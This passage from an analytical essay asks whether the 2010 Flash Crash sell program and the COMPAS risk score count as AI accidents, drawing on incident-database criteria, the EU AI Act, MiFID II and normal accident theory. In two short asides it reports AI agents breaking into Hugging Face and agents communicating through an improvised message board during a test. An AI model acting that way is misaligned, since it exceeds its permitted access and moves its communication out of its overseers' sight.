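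They also ask whether the harm would have happened without the system, which need not have been the main cause. This is one of five questions in their test for new entries. The answers below are for the 2010 sell program, COMPAS in Broward County and the Dartmouth study.

| Question | Sell program | COMPAS in Broward County | Dartmouth study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a specific event? | Yes | Yes, if the scores of 2013 and 2014 count as one episode | No |
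| Is there an identifiable AI system? | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Did the system help to cause the harm? | Probably | Probably, for some defendants | Not applicable |
| Was there harm or near harm? | Yes | Probably, though nobody has counted the people affected | None from the study |
| Is the evidence adequate? | For the sale, yes; for the use of AI, no | For the error rates, yes; for individual decisions, it is thin | For accuracy, yes |

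COMPAS easily passes the second question because it predicts new offences and sorts people into low, medium and high risk. Both abilities are on the guide's list, even if a regression with a few inputs supplies them. The sell program multiplied the last minute's volume by 0.09. It did not predict the price or classify market conditions. The guide's criterion is what the machine can do, so the program does not qualify just because it replaced traders who had used judgement in the company's earlier, slower sale. It did not do the difficult part of their work.

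Incident 28 might qualify under a broader reading. If some of the sixteen high-frequency traders used programs that forecast prices, then AI in the guide's sense was active in the market that afternoon. But an entry needs one system that passes both the AI question and the but-for question, and the research on the high-frequency programs does not establish that they caused the crash. The sell program probably passes the but-for question but not the AI question.

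Causation is harder to establish for COMPAS. The judge in Loomis's case said he would have given the same sentence without the score. But Hoffmann describes another case in which a defendant's sentence was reduced on appeal, and the judge later admitted that the COMPAS score had influenced him towards a harsher sentence. That admission is enough to establish but-for causation in that case, but not to estimate how often scores had this effect.

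Under the guide, part of the COMPAS material might also be an "issue" rather than an incident. Atherton and McGregor use that term for a hazard that has not yet led to a known incident, and they apply it to studies that report only a statistical pattern, without identifiable events. Incident 40 fits that description well. Incident 11 has a stronger case for remaining an incident, because ProPublica studied real scores given to known people in one county. However, the guide recommends using the date when harm first occurred over the date of publication, so the entry should probably be dated 2013 or 2014 instead of 2016.

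The guide barely covers rule-based programs. Atherton and McGregor mention rules only as one possible part of an AI system and do not consider programs made only of rules. Their instructions on older records mostly concern names and labels. They want editors to merge duplicate entities and move products out of the developer field, which would correct the strange developer entry in Incident 11. They do not ask editors to check whether each old entry involved AI, and they prefer planned clean-ups to changes made whenever an old label looks wrong. They say a record may need to be reclassified or removed if later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved. That would give an editor grounds to reopen Incident 28, although the main evidence against AI involvement has been public since 2010.

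### CSET's annotators and the OECD's definition

CSET says its staff applied their own taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, and then stopped. Two annotators classified each incident independently, others reviewed their answers, and a random selection was checked again. Under the instructions in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, annotators can answer "maybe" on whether the system was AI, and they record separately whether the technology's behaviour is directly and clearly linked to the harm.

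The annotators could also enter the system's methods in their own words. The suggestions include "rules" alongside neural networks and random forests, so a rule-based system could evidently count as AI. According to the instructions, there will usually be too little information to complete the field. By these standards, the sell program would probably get a "maybe" for AI and a "yes" for the link to harm, while COMPAS would probably get a "yes" for AI and a "maybe" for the link. Under this taxonomy, the pages for Incident 28 and Incident 11 show only the incident's number and no answers.

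The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* count incidents by sector, first for all annotated incidents and then for only those that meet CSET's full definition of AI harm. Comparing the two counts gives some idea of how many entries don't meet the definition.

| Sector | All annotated incidents | Incidents that meet the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 |
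| Financial and insurance activities | 7 | 4 |
| All sectors added together | 268 | 174 |

The totals count an incident more than once if it belongs to several sectors. About 35 per cent of the sector entries drop out. An incident can drop out because nobody identifiable was harmed, no harm occurred, the link was unclear or the system was not AI. The share that dropped out for lack of AI is therefore at most about a third, and probably much less. Hoffmann notes that CSET did not choose its original sample at random, so the figure may not hold for the whole database.

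The OECD runs an incident monitor that covers similar events, and its definition of an incident allows an indirect link to harm. This makes it easier to include a score that influences a judge, but not the sell program, because the definition still requires an AI system. The definition also excludes near misses, so the Dartmouth study would not count even if the "near miss" label were right.

### Counts, trends and searches

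Broad inclusion and duplicate entries make totals hard to interpret. Hoffmann writes of incidents involving "algorithmic systems and AI", but others can easily drop "algorithmic systems" when they repeat her total. Older and test copies of the two COMPAS entries place both in law enforcement, so a single score may account for two of the 16 incidents in that sector. The entries also list different developers, Northpointe and equivant, which are two names for the same company, so the database's *Northpointe* page shows only Incident 11.

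Counts of accidents vary even more. In the older CSET taxonomy, 72 of 100 incidents were accidents, 4 were deliberate or expected, and the rest were unclear. In MIT's *Incident overview*, which uses a language model to classify the database's incidents, about half are intentional. Some of this difference is probably real, because the newer incidents include many deepfakes and scams. But the MIT scheme counts an outcome as intentional if it was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and its label for the Flash Crash shows that the classification can depend heavily on which participant's intent is considered.

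Trends in the number of entries have a similar weakness. One assistant gathered the early entries by searching for events that were already well known, while later ones came from news coverage and submitted reports. A rise could come from more harm, more AI in use, more press interest or more work by editors. Atherton and McGregor warn against treating counts as safety rates without knowing how widely the systems were used. Old entries such as Incident 28 also distort the trend, because they extend the record back to 2010 without including the many other software failures of that period that nobody called AI.

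Searches by technique are the least reliable. In the older taxonomy, only 19 of about 100 incidents are tagged "machine learning", and facial recognition, which normally depends on machine learning, has a separate tag. The technique listed for Incident 40 is "law enforcement algorithm", which is a use rather than a technique. If the test copy of Incident 28 reflected the real labels, a search for machine learning would have returned the Flash Crash and missed COMPAS, even though only COMPAS is known to have been fitted to data. The site's automatic suggestions are no more reliable, since those for the Flash Crash include Tesla's factory robots and a security robot that drove into a fountain.

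Errors can also spread beyond the database. AVID, a separate collection of AI vulnerabilities, repeats the description in Incident 11 word for word and lists Northpointe as both developer and deployer.

The choice of which incidents to include affects the conclusions drawn from them as well as the total. Hoffmann concludes that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with how capable a model is. Her examples include COMPAS and an Arkansas algorithm that used a questionnaire to set hours of home care for disabled people, and made wrong calculations for more than 19 per cent of them. If simple systems like these were excluded, the remaining incidents would involve more capable systems on average. But excluding them would also make her claim impossible to test, because the test requires comparing simple systems with more capable ones. A stronger objection to her claim is that a count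 of incidents cannot establish a correlation either way without figures for how many systems of each kind were in use.

*Defining an "AI Incident"* explains why the AI Incident Database includes cases broadly. Computer scientists and philosophers have long disagreed about what AI is, and no clear line separates algorithms from intelligence, so the editors accept or reject reports under a set of rules that grows with experience. Broad inclusion also has a practical advantage. Press reports seldom explain how a system worked, and a strict test would exclude many harmful events simply because a company had kept its method secret, as Northpointe did. That is a good reason for an archive to include doubtful cases, but less of a reason to describe them all in the same words. A database field that distinguished written rules, fitted scores, trained models and goal-directed systems, with "unknown"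 as an option, would let researchers leave Incident 28 out of a count of systems that learn without removing it from the archive.

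## European Union law: would these systems count as AI?

The editors of the AI Incident Database can include a doubtful case without doing much harm. Legislators have to be more careful, because their definition determines who has legal duties. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, defines "AI system". The Act entered into force in August 2024 and never applied to the American software of 2010 and 2016, but someone could use similar software in Europe today.

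### The seven elements

Under Article 3, an AI system is machine-based, works with some autonomy, may adapt after deployment and has explicit or implicit objectives. It also "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they must be able to affect a physical or virtual environment. The definition closely follows the OECD's, but the OECD mentions autonomy and adaptiveness only in a second sentence, as properties that vary between AI systems. The EU amended other parts of Article 3 in 2026 but left this definition unchanged.

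The *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain each element of the definition. The European Commission, the EU's executive, approved them in draft in February 2025 and adopted them that July. They aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Most elements of the definition exclude very little. A program that calculates a result from data a clerk has typed in has enough autonomy. Adaptiveness is optional, so a formula that never changes in use can still qualify.

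The difficult element is inference. The Commission reads it mainly as a requirement that developers built the system with a technique that lets it derive a way of producing outputs, either machine learning or a "logic- and knowledge-based" approach, such as an expert system. Recital 12, in the Act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons" to carry out operations automatically.

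These statements are hard to reconcile, since people also write the rules of an expert system. The Commission gives early expert systems for medical diagnosis as a prominent example of AI, but elsewhere mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert systems". Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary on the February version, complained that the guidelines magnified the recital's contradictions and gave examples with no obvious logic.

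### What the Commission leaves out

The guidelines exclude basic data processing, in which a program follows fixed human instructions without any learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage of its development or use. One example is a database search for everyone who bought a certain product last month.

They also exclude classical heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding approximate solutions. Their example is a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions without having learned from data. A goal-directed system can therefore fall outside the definition. Yet the Commission includes "search and optimisation methods" in its list of AI techniques, and such a chess program uses both.

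Simple prediction systems are those whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". The Commission excludes them even if they technically use machine learning. Its examples include always predicting that a share's price will equal its past average, and using last week's average temperature as tomorrow's forecast.

The Commission mentions regression in a passage about mathematical optimisation. It excludes systems that improve such optimisation, or that accelerate and approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". It reasons that these systems can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and says that many years of established use may be a sign of this. The passage may mean that an ordinary logistic regression is not AI, or it may cover only software that makes a calculation faster. The second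 reading would fit the examples that follow, such as programs that speed up physics simulations or allocate satellite bandwidth.

### The sell program and the score, element by element

| Element | 2010 sell program | Score like COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Yes | Yes |
| Some autonomy | Yes, it placed its own orders | Yes, it calculates a score from what staff enter |
| Adapts after deployment (optional) | No | No |
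| Objectives | Sell 75,000 contracts at 9 per cent of volume | Predict new offences |
| Infers how to generate outputs | Almost certainly not | Disputed |
| Type of output | Decisions | Predictions |
| Can affect an environment | Yes, the market | Yes, through the people who read it |

The sell program does not meet the inference requirement because people wrote its whole method. It did not reason from encoded knowledge to any new conclusion, as a knowledge-based system must. A lawyer could argue that the 9 per cent rule was enough because it encoded a trader's knowledge about how fast to sell, but on that reading recital 12 would exclude almost nothing.

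The Q-learning traders that Dou and colleagues simulated would count as AI, since the Commission lists reinforcement learning among AI techniques. But the Act would impose few duties in their case. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, notes that AI-based trading is not currently on the list of high-risk uses, though the list is reviewed annually. Classifying the sell program as AI would therefore make almost no practical difference under this law.

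The answer matters much more for the score. Northpointe estimated the weights from past defendants whose later records it knew, which matches the Commission's description of supervised learning, where a system learns from inputs paired with correct outputs. The supplier of such a score could cite the passage on regression to argue otherwise, and the method is well established, since formulas for predicting parole violations are far older than COMPAS. One could reply that the score predicts what people will do and does not speed up any optimisation.

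The supplier could also rely on the exclusion for simple prediction. Most of the Commission's examples are plain averages, which would give every defendant the same risk. COMPAS performs better than an average because it ranks people. But Dressel and Farid's two-input formula was just as accurate as COMPAS. If that formula counts as a basic statistical rule, COMPAS is outside the definition, and so is a neural network with the same accuracy. Taken literally, the exclusion makes a program's status depend on how predictable its subject is. The result could also depend on the measure of performance, because predicting that nobody would commit a violent offence was as accurate as COMPAS but cannot rank anyone by risk.

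A fitted reoffending score is probably an AI system under the Act. The Act lists predicting reoffending among its high-risk uses, and a definition that excluded ordinary regressions would leave out many of the tools people use for it. The supplier's argument is still serious, because much of it comes from the Commission's own text.

### Banned, high-risk or neither

If the COMPAS score counts as AI, it may be illegal under the EU AI Act. Article 5(1)(d) bans AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The ban exempts AI that supports a human assessment of someone's part in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025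 and carry fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate things like a person's behaviour, so a COMPAS score almost certainly involves it. Lawyers could disagree about whether the score is based "solely" on profiling. The supplier would say that a criminal record consists of verifiable facts. An opponent would answer that using a formula to predict behaviour from that record is itself profiling, and that the facts concern old offences rather than the one being predicted. Lawyers could also disagree about whether "solely" applies to the score alone or to the judge's whole assessment, which would normally draw on other information too.

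A score that avoids the ban would probably be high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and one entry covers AI used by or for law enforcement authorities to assess the risk of reoffending. Article 3 defines these authorities to include public bodies that carry out criminal penalties, so prisons and probation services could qualify. Another entry covers AI that helps courts interpret facts and apply the law, though lawyers could argue about whether a risk score does that.

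High-risk systems are legal but must meet requirements, including ones on accuracy, risk and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, state that human involvement does not change a system's classification. In *Loomis*, by contrast, the Wisconsin court relied heavily on the scores being advisory. Suppliers can exempt some systems that do only minor or preparatory work, but not those that profile people.

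The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027. A score already in use by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although stricter transitional rules apply to systems meant for public authorities. Until December 2027, a COMPAS-like score is therefore either banned or not subject to the high-risk duties.

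The Act also defines a "serious incident", its closest equivalent to an AI accident, which must involve a system that counts as AI. The term includes serious harm to property, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The 2010 crash was probably too brief to count as irreversible disruption, but a discriminatory risk score could qualify as a breach of fundamental rights obligations.

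### Trading rules that ignore learning

The EU regulates trading software under another law, MiFID II, its main directive on investment firms and markets. Under MiFID II, trading is algorithmic if a computer algorithm automatically sets any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, describes an algorithm as a "computerised set of instructions or rules" and counts splitting a large order into smaller ones as algorithmic trading. The sell program chose the size and timing of its orders, so MiFID II would clearly cover it.

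The sell program's written rules therefore take it outside the AI Act but help to bring it within MiFID II. Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading* reproduces the British version of a supplementary EU rule, under which a system that decides "according to pre-determined parameters" counts as having no or limited human intervention. Conversely, a neural network that only suggests trades to a person, who then sets and places the orders, is an AI system but does not engage in algorithmic trading.

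When it set out the detailed rules, the European Commission (2016) explained that the risks can arise in any trading model that uses electronic means. Firms must test their algorithms before use and after any material change, to avoid contributing to disorderly markets. Their systems must cope with twice the highest volume of the past six months. Firms must also check orders automatically before they reach an exchange, with limits on price, order value, order volume, number of messages and repeated execution. The limit on repeated execution could have stopped Knight Capital's runaway function in 2012.

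It is less clear that the rules would have stopped the 2010 sale. Limits on individual orders would have missed it because it was split into many small orders. ESMA expects firms to apply value and volume limits to the original "parent" order as well, so someone would have had to set a limit with a 75,000-contract sale in mind. The order might still have passed, since the customer did want to sell that much. A price limit fixed at the start could have stopped the program during the fall, but one that followed the market down would not have. The duty to test for disorderly effects might have helped more, because a simulation in which traders quickly resold the contracts would have shown the program speeding up in response to its own sales.

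The duties might also have fallen on someone other than the fund company. ESMA explains that if a client with direct access to an exchange is not a regulated investment firm, the firm providing the access is solely responsible.

Another set of duties responds to the crash more directly. Norton Rose Fulbright's *MiFID II MiFIR series* explains that events such as the Flash Crash made lawmakers worry that automated market makers would withdraw when prices became volatile. MiFID II therefore requires these firms to agree with exchanges on how they will provide prices, and to have systems that can fulfil those agreements. These duties address the disappearance of buyers, which would be a danger whether or not the market makers' programs used machine learning.

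These rules did not prevent a flash crash in the Nordic markets in 2022, which led ESMA and national regulators to review firms' controls in 2024. They found that most firms had controls, but practices differed and were not always robust.

Programs that learn also fit the rules imperfectly. ESMA notes that neither MiFID II nor its main technical standard for trading firms specifically addresses AI. It advises firms to consider testing again after retraining a model, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change. A Q-learning program that keeps learning changes after every trade, so its owner would have to decide when those changes had become material. The limits on orders would also do little to stop programs from colluding by ordering less.

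### How wide should the definition be?

Data Protection Report describes much debate and lobbying over the definition of AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law, dates the Commission's proposal to 2021 and records that the Parliament and the member states' governments then made several changes. The proposal listed statistical approaches among the techniques that count as AI. That wording would have settled the dispute about COMPAS, but it would also have covered a shop's sales forecast based on a fitted trend.

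People who prefer a narrower definition object that a broader one would burden ordinary software like this. For most software the burden would be small, because the Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to have no duties under the Act. The shop would have none even if its forecast counted as AI. The objection is stronger within the high-risk areas. Suppose a welfare office uses a spreadsheet to apply an income limit that parliament has set. Under a very broad definition, the office might need much the same paperwork as one that scores applicants with a neural network, although anyone could check the spreadsheet against the statute.

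Conventus Law's *EU*, an article by the law firm Linklaters, suggests the Act's definition of AI may matter little in practice. It calls the Act "inch wide; mile deep" and argues that the uses it regulates heavily need sophisticated technology, which will often clearly be AI. COMPAS is a counterexample, because predicting reoffending is one of these uses, and a formula with a few inputs can do it.

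A narrow definition also draws distinctions that matter little to a defendant, who would be no better off if a wrong label came from a system outside the Act. A computer program that added up the points of an older risk scale would follow rules written solely by people and fall outside the Act, while a score with similar questions but weights fitted to data would probably fall inside. If a clerk applied the business-card rules of Cynthia Rudin's team by hand, the score would not come from a machine-based system.

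One defence of the narrow definition is that simple rules need less special regulation because they are easier to inspect and correct. This is true of the welfare office's spreadsheet, but a supplier can keep a simple formula secret, as Northpointe did. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, whatever the technique, but a court that treats the score as advice could argue that its decisions are not based solely on the score.

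MiFID II avoids the problem by defining the activity instead of the technique. Its definition is very broad, and ESMA observes that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception. Legislators could accept this breadth because the rules concern a single industry where any automated order can do damage. A similar law for criminal justice could cover every formula officials use to predict reoffending, including the old points scales, whether or not they count as AI.

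## The arguments for and against counting them

People who describe the Flash Crash and COMPAS as AI accidents usually also draw conclusions about who was to blame, what needs fixing and what newer systems will do. Most arguments about the label are about these conclusions. European legislators had to decide what counts as AI because legal duties depend on it, but none depend on whether these two cases were AI accidents.

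### Why a broad label appeals

One argument for counting both cases is that, in each, someone handed a decision to software, the software handled it badly and someone else was harmed. A wrong score that keeps a defendant in jail does the same harm whether or not it came from a regression, so by this reasoning the technique shouldn't decide whether the case counts.

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, come close to this view. From more than 800 cases, they kept 283, dating from 2012 to 2021, in which the technology itself had failed and somebody had presented it as AI, machine learning or data-driven. They therefore selected systems by what people claimed about them, not by how they worked. One of their examples is a formula that Idaho used to limit Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. The state called it a trade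 secret until a court ordered its disclosure. Its makers turned out to have thrown out two thirds of their records because of errors before they calculated the formula. Officials who reviewed appeals felt they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question its results.

COMPAS would probably meet the "data-driven" criterion, because Northpointe derived the score's weights from data. The 2010 sell program probably wouldn't, since nobody seems to have presented it as AI and it followed its instructions. The argument also shows only that harm from software deserves attention whatever the technique. A payroll error can make a family lose its home, but few people would call that an AI accident. With COMPAS, the judge also never fully handed over the decision.

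Another argument for counting them is that people study accidents to prevent more of them, so cases with the same causes belong together. The sell program treated volume as a sign of willing buyers, and COMPAS treated arrests as a sign of crime. Systems that learn can fail in the same way, by relying on a measure that doesn't match its purpose. Amodei and colleagues' broad definition of an accident supports this grouping, because it requires only that a system built for some task produced harmful and unexpected results. But people can learn from a case without reclassifying it, as when an air accident investigator learns about tired crews from a train crash. Many writers who cite the Flash Crash need it only as a precedent, and a shared cause is enough for that.

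A third argument is that if legal duties apply only to AI, the seller of a harmful tool has a reason to say "it is only regression". *Demystifying AI in Criminal Justice* (2025), a chapter written for an Oxford handbook, reports that vendors of criminal justice software commonly market their products as artificial intelligence, and that older tools, including payroll systems, sentencing guidelines and risk assessments of prisoners, "can be relabeled as AI". A company could therefore sell a tool to customers as AI while telling regulators that it isn't.

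Legislators can prevent this by regulating the use instead of the technique, as the EU's trading rules do. Some existing law doesn't depend on the word "AI" either. Raji and colleagues point out that the US Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading claims about a product without proving intent to deceive, and that goods come with an implied warranty that they are fit for their ordinary purpose. However, these laws do little for a defendant who gets a wrong risk score. A warranty mainly protects the buyer, which in Florida was the county. Product liability law covers injured people who bought nothing, but Raji and colleagues found in 2022 that defective software had never led to a product liability verdict. These remedies also work best against products that plainly don't work, and COMPAS predicted arrests about as well as the alternatives. The argument about sellers is therefore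 a good reason to count COMPAS wherever the law still depends on the word "AI", but a weak reason to count the sell program, because the main trading rules apply however a program was built.

### Four objections

If written rules count as AI, it is hard to say what doesn't. *Demystifying AI in Criminal Justice* lists a thermostat from about 1620 among the forerunners of AI applications and describes land mines as an old kind of autonomous weapon. A rule that sells 9 per cent of volume is not obviously more intelligent than a thermostat. If both are AI, "AI accident" means little more than "accident with a machine". People who work on preventing accidents already struggle with this problem. The first key insight in The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) is that definitions of "AI incidents" are inconsistent and unclear.

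Narrower boundaries can be just as odd, though. *Demystifying AI in Criminal Justice* describes two ways for a computer to find the average length of 100,000 probation sentences, both of which give the same answer. It can apply the usual formula, which people rarely call AI, or it can try millions of values and keep the one that fits the sentences best, which many would now call machine learning. By this standard, logistic regression is AI because a computer has to search for the weights, while ordinary linear regression is not because a formula gives them directly, although no defendant would notice the difference. The objection about boundaries is more convincing for the sell program, whose single number came from people, than for COMPAS.

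The label may also lead people to the wrong remedy. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argue that people who think in terms of accidents tend to look only at the last step before the harm, and so call for more careful engineers or more reliable systems. Their example is the fatal Uber crash of 2018. The car detected the pedestrian early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, which a better vision system would not have removed.

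The word "AI" can also steer people towards particular remedies. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that people who see AI as a normal technology will reach fundamentally different conclusions about how to reduce its risks, including accidents. Someone who believes that AI caused the Flash Crash may want better AI rather than a limit on how far a price can move, which the stock market lacked. Something similar may have happened with COMPAS. Raji and colleagues observe that fairness researchers often look for a balance between fairness and accuracy, which assumes that the original model is valid. A better balance would not have corrected the arrest records or disclosed Northpointe's weights.

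This objection applies mainly to people who read the label but not the details of the case. In 2010 American regulators investigated the crash as a market event, and the first circuit breakers for individual shares were being tested within weeks. A list of AI failures included the crash six years later, but this did not affect those remedies.

Another objection is that the label hides the people responsible. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, criticizes the phrase "autonomous behavior" because it seems to explain a failure without identifying anyone responsible. If a system deletes a company's live software, for example, people designed its training, gave it permission to delete things and approved its use. Raji and Dobbe likewise found that investigators of real accidents seldom blamed a technical malfunction alone. Calling the older cases "AI accidents" leaves out the fund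 company that set no price limit, the Northpointe staff who chose what the score would predict, and the county that used the score before trial.

"Accident" can also sound like an excuse. *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is about risks to human survival. One commenter took the post to mean that many disasters would be unintended but negligent, and so fall between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people readily blame companies for accidents involving their products, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes. He seems right about Boeing, whose name is attached to the aircraft, but it is less clear that he is right about the Flash Crash, because "AI trading software" doesn't identify a company. A writer could meet the objection by keeping the label "accident" and adding who chose the instruction.

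The remaining objection is that readers who learn that AI systems have already crashed a market may take this as evidence about systems that learn and pursue goals, though no such system is known to have caused the crash. Raji and colleagues borrow Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for criticism that exaggerates a technology's powers as much as its advertising does. They gave fears of losing control of AI as an example and considered them very premature. That judgement looks weaker since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but their warning still applies to anyone who cites a 2010 trading rule based on volume to show how powerful AI is.

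In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, Maas (2018) warns that familiar accidents with factory robots, driverless cars and chatbots are misleading "type specimens" for AI accidents, because failures spread differently in networks of opaque systems. A paragraph later, he writes that "leading AI architectures" have demonstrated a risk of flash crashes. He cites the 2016 list by Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, whose entry for the crash has no proper source. His main argument doesn't depend on this claim, because it uses a theory of accidents that applies to any technology.

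### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and published it in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. The theory supports a third position, that the Flash Crash was an accident of a complex system and that it doesn't much matter whether the software was AI.

Perrow classified systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly their parts are coupled. In a system with linear interactions, such as an assembly line, one step follows another and operators can see where a fault began. In a complex one, parts affect each other through hidden routes and feedback, so operators have to guess what is happening from incomplete signs. At Three Mile Island, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, which added to the confusion. Tight coupling means there is "no slack or buffer or give"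 between parts, so a problem in one reaches the next before anybody can step in. Perrow argued that a system with both complex interactions and tight coupling will sooner or later have an accident that its operators cannot understand in time, even if each part has only small faults. He called such accidents normal because they come from the system's design.

Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, turn the two questions into a rating of the risk of such an accident.

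| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

The markets of May 2010 belong in the top right corner. Arbitrageurs linked futures to shares within seconds, and no firm could see what the others' programs would do. Williams and Yampolskiy use automated stock trading as an example of tight coupling because it can go from apparent normality to catastrophe before operators realise anything is wrong. The theory also explains why precautions made the crash worse. Maas notes that safety devices add parts that can interact in unexpected ways, as happened when many market makers' systems stopped at their preset limits and removed most of the buyers from the market.

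COMPAS belongs near the bottom left. Maas makes an exception for biased algorithms in sentencing, because human organisations act on their output slowly and have some time to notice errors. He is right that a wrong score doesn't set off a chain of others within seconds. But a judge with a week to think about a score of 8 still could not see how Northpointe had weighted the answers, and the difference in error rates became visible only when reporters compared thousands of scores with later arrests. Normal accident theory therefore describes the Flash Crash well but explains little about COMPAS, whose "low" rating means that a sudden chain of failures is unlikely, not that the score does little harm.

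The theory's critics include supporters of high reliability theory, which starts from organisations that run dangerous technology for long periods without major accidents. These organisations put safety first, train constantly, keep backups, and let people on the spot make decisions within a strong common culture. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt to reconcile the two theories, in which a good safety record makes people complacent over time and everyday practice drifts away from the written procedures, leaving the organisation unprepared for an unusual event. They also quote the remark that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if the accident would take longer to happen than the system will be in use.

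A similar drift may have occurred at OpenAI in June 2026, when staff found agents using an improvised message board and let the test continue. A reliable organisation's culture is harder to reproduce in a market, where firms are rivals and their staff don't train together. Exchanges and regulators therefore have to rely more on controls that work without cooperation, such as trading pauses and price bands.

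Maas expects AI systems to be at least as prone to normal accidents as nuclear power or aviation, because many are opaque as well as fast. He suggests, among other things, loosening the links between systems and using a variety of designs so that they don't all fail together, both of which would have helped in the 2010 Flash Crash. He also warns against relying on a human supervisor who has no real chance to intervene and ends up taking the blame.

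### Structural risk

Zwetsloot and Dafoe look for causes further back than Perrow does. They use "structural risk" for harm that arises because a technology changes the situation in which people act, even if it works as intended and nobody misuses it. Their example is the European railways before the First World War. According to one disputed interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped to start and widen the war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to know why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

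A rough check for structural risk is whether the danger would have been much the same if one person or firm had acted differently. If the fund company had sold more slowly on 6 May, the crash would probably not have happened that afternoon. But market makers would still have been free to withdraw, and another large sale could have come when the market was just as thin. The sale that triggered the crash therefore fits the usual idea of an accident, but the market's fragility was a structural risk.

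The check also gives a mixed result for COMPAS. Northpointe could have published its weights, and the county could have used a different scale. Neither step would have changed the difference in recorded rearrest rates, which accounts for much of the gap in false positives. Shah objects that "structural" suggests nobody was at fault. This is a real danger with COMPAS, because a company could blame the arrest records and ignore its own choices.

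### Testing whether a lesson carries over

Calling the two cases accidents of automation or complex systems avoids the dispute about AI, but doesn't settle what they can teach about newer systems. Each proposed lesson can be checked separately by naming the mechanism said to have caused the harm, confirming that it operated in the older case, and checking whether the newer system has the properties that mechanism requires.

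**"Feedback loops between fast systems can turn a small disturbance into a crash."** In this mechanism, one program's action moves a signal such as a price, and other programs respond by moving it further in the same direction. Suppose each contract sold leads to g more sales in the next round. If g is less than 1, an initial sale of S contracts leads to a total of

S / (1 − g).

Suppose initial sales of S = 1,000 set off further rounds of selling, each g times the size of the last. Total sales are 2,000 if g is 0.5 and 10,000 if g is 0.9. If g is 1 or more, the selling continues until something outside the loop stops it. The formula has no term for how the programs acquired their behaviour. The loop needs programs that respond to the same signal and push it further, a g close to or above 1, rounds too fast for people to interrupt, and too few traders willing to buy.

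Trading agents built on language models can have these properties. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated agents that sold when prices fell made a crash almost twice as deep. Henning and colleagues tested 20 copies of a single model that also watched the same price, but the copies didn't reliably chase it and produced no large bubbles. The claim therefore applies to only some systems that learn, and sharing a model is not enough to make it apply.

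The check also stays valid for less time if the program learns. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a fault called bursting in early adaptive controllers, which kept adjusting their own settings to the machinery they controlled. During long calm periods, the controllers received too little information to estimate those settings, so the settings drifted until the machinery suddenly began to oscillate. The oscillation supplied the missing information, and the controller settled down again. A trading program that keeps learning could drift in a similar way, so a firm that measured a safe g in a calm month could not assume g would still be safe a year later. The fixed rule used in 2010 could not drift, although its effect still depended on how quickly other traders resold.

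**"A system that is fair by one measure can be unfair by another."** COMPAS was equally reliable across groups but had unequal false positive rates. This conflict is a matter of arithmetic. It can arise in any system that sorts people from groups with different base rates and makes some mistakes, even if the system doesn't learn, have goals or act quickly.

Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to flag patients who will develop a disease. In one group 10 per cent develop it, and in another 5 per cent. In both groups, half the flagged patients develop the disease, and the network flags 80 per cent of those who will develop it. Chouldechova's formula then gives a false positive rate of 8.9 per cent in the first group and 4.2 per cent in the second. The network has every property on the list, so the claim applies fully to it. *Demystifying AI in Criminal Justice* draws the same lesson for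 AI in general, that there are different kinds of fairness and "you can't have them all".

COMPAS illustrates this result but isn't evidence for it, because the proof would hold if COMPAS had never existed. The size of the disparity in Broward County doesn't carry over to other cases, because it depended on local arrests and on ProPublica's decision to count medium scores as predictions of reoffending. The claim would apply to a chatbot if an employer used it to sort job applicants, but not if it only wrote letters.

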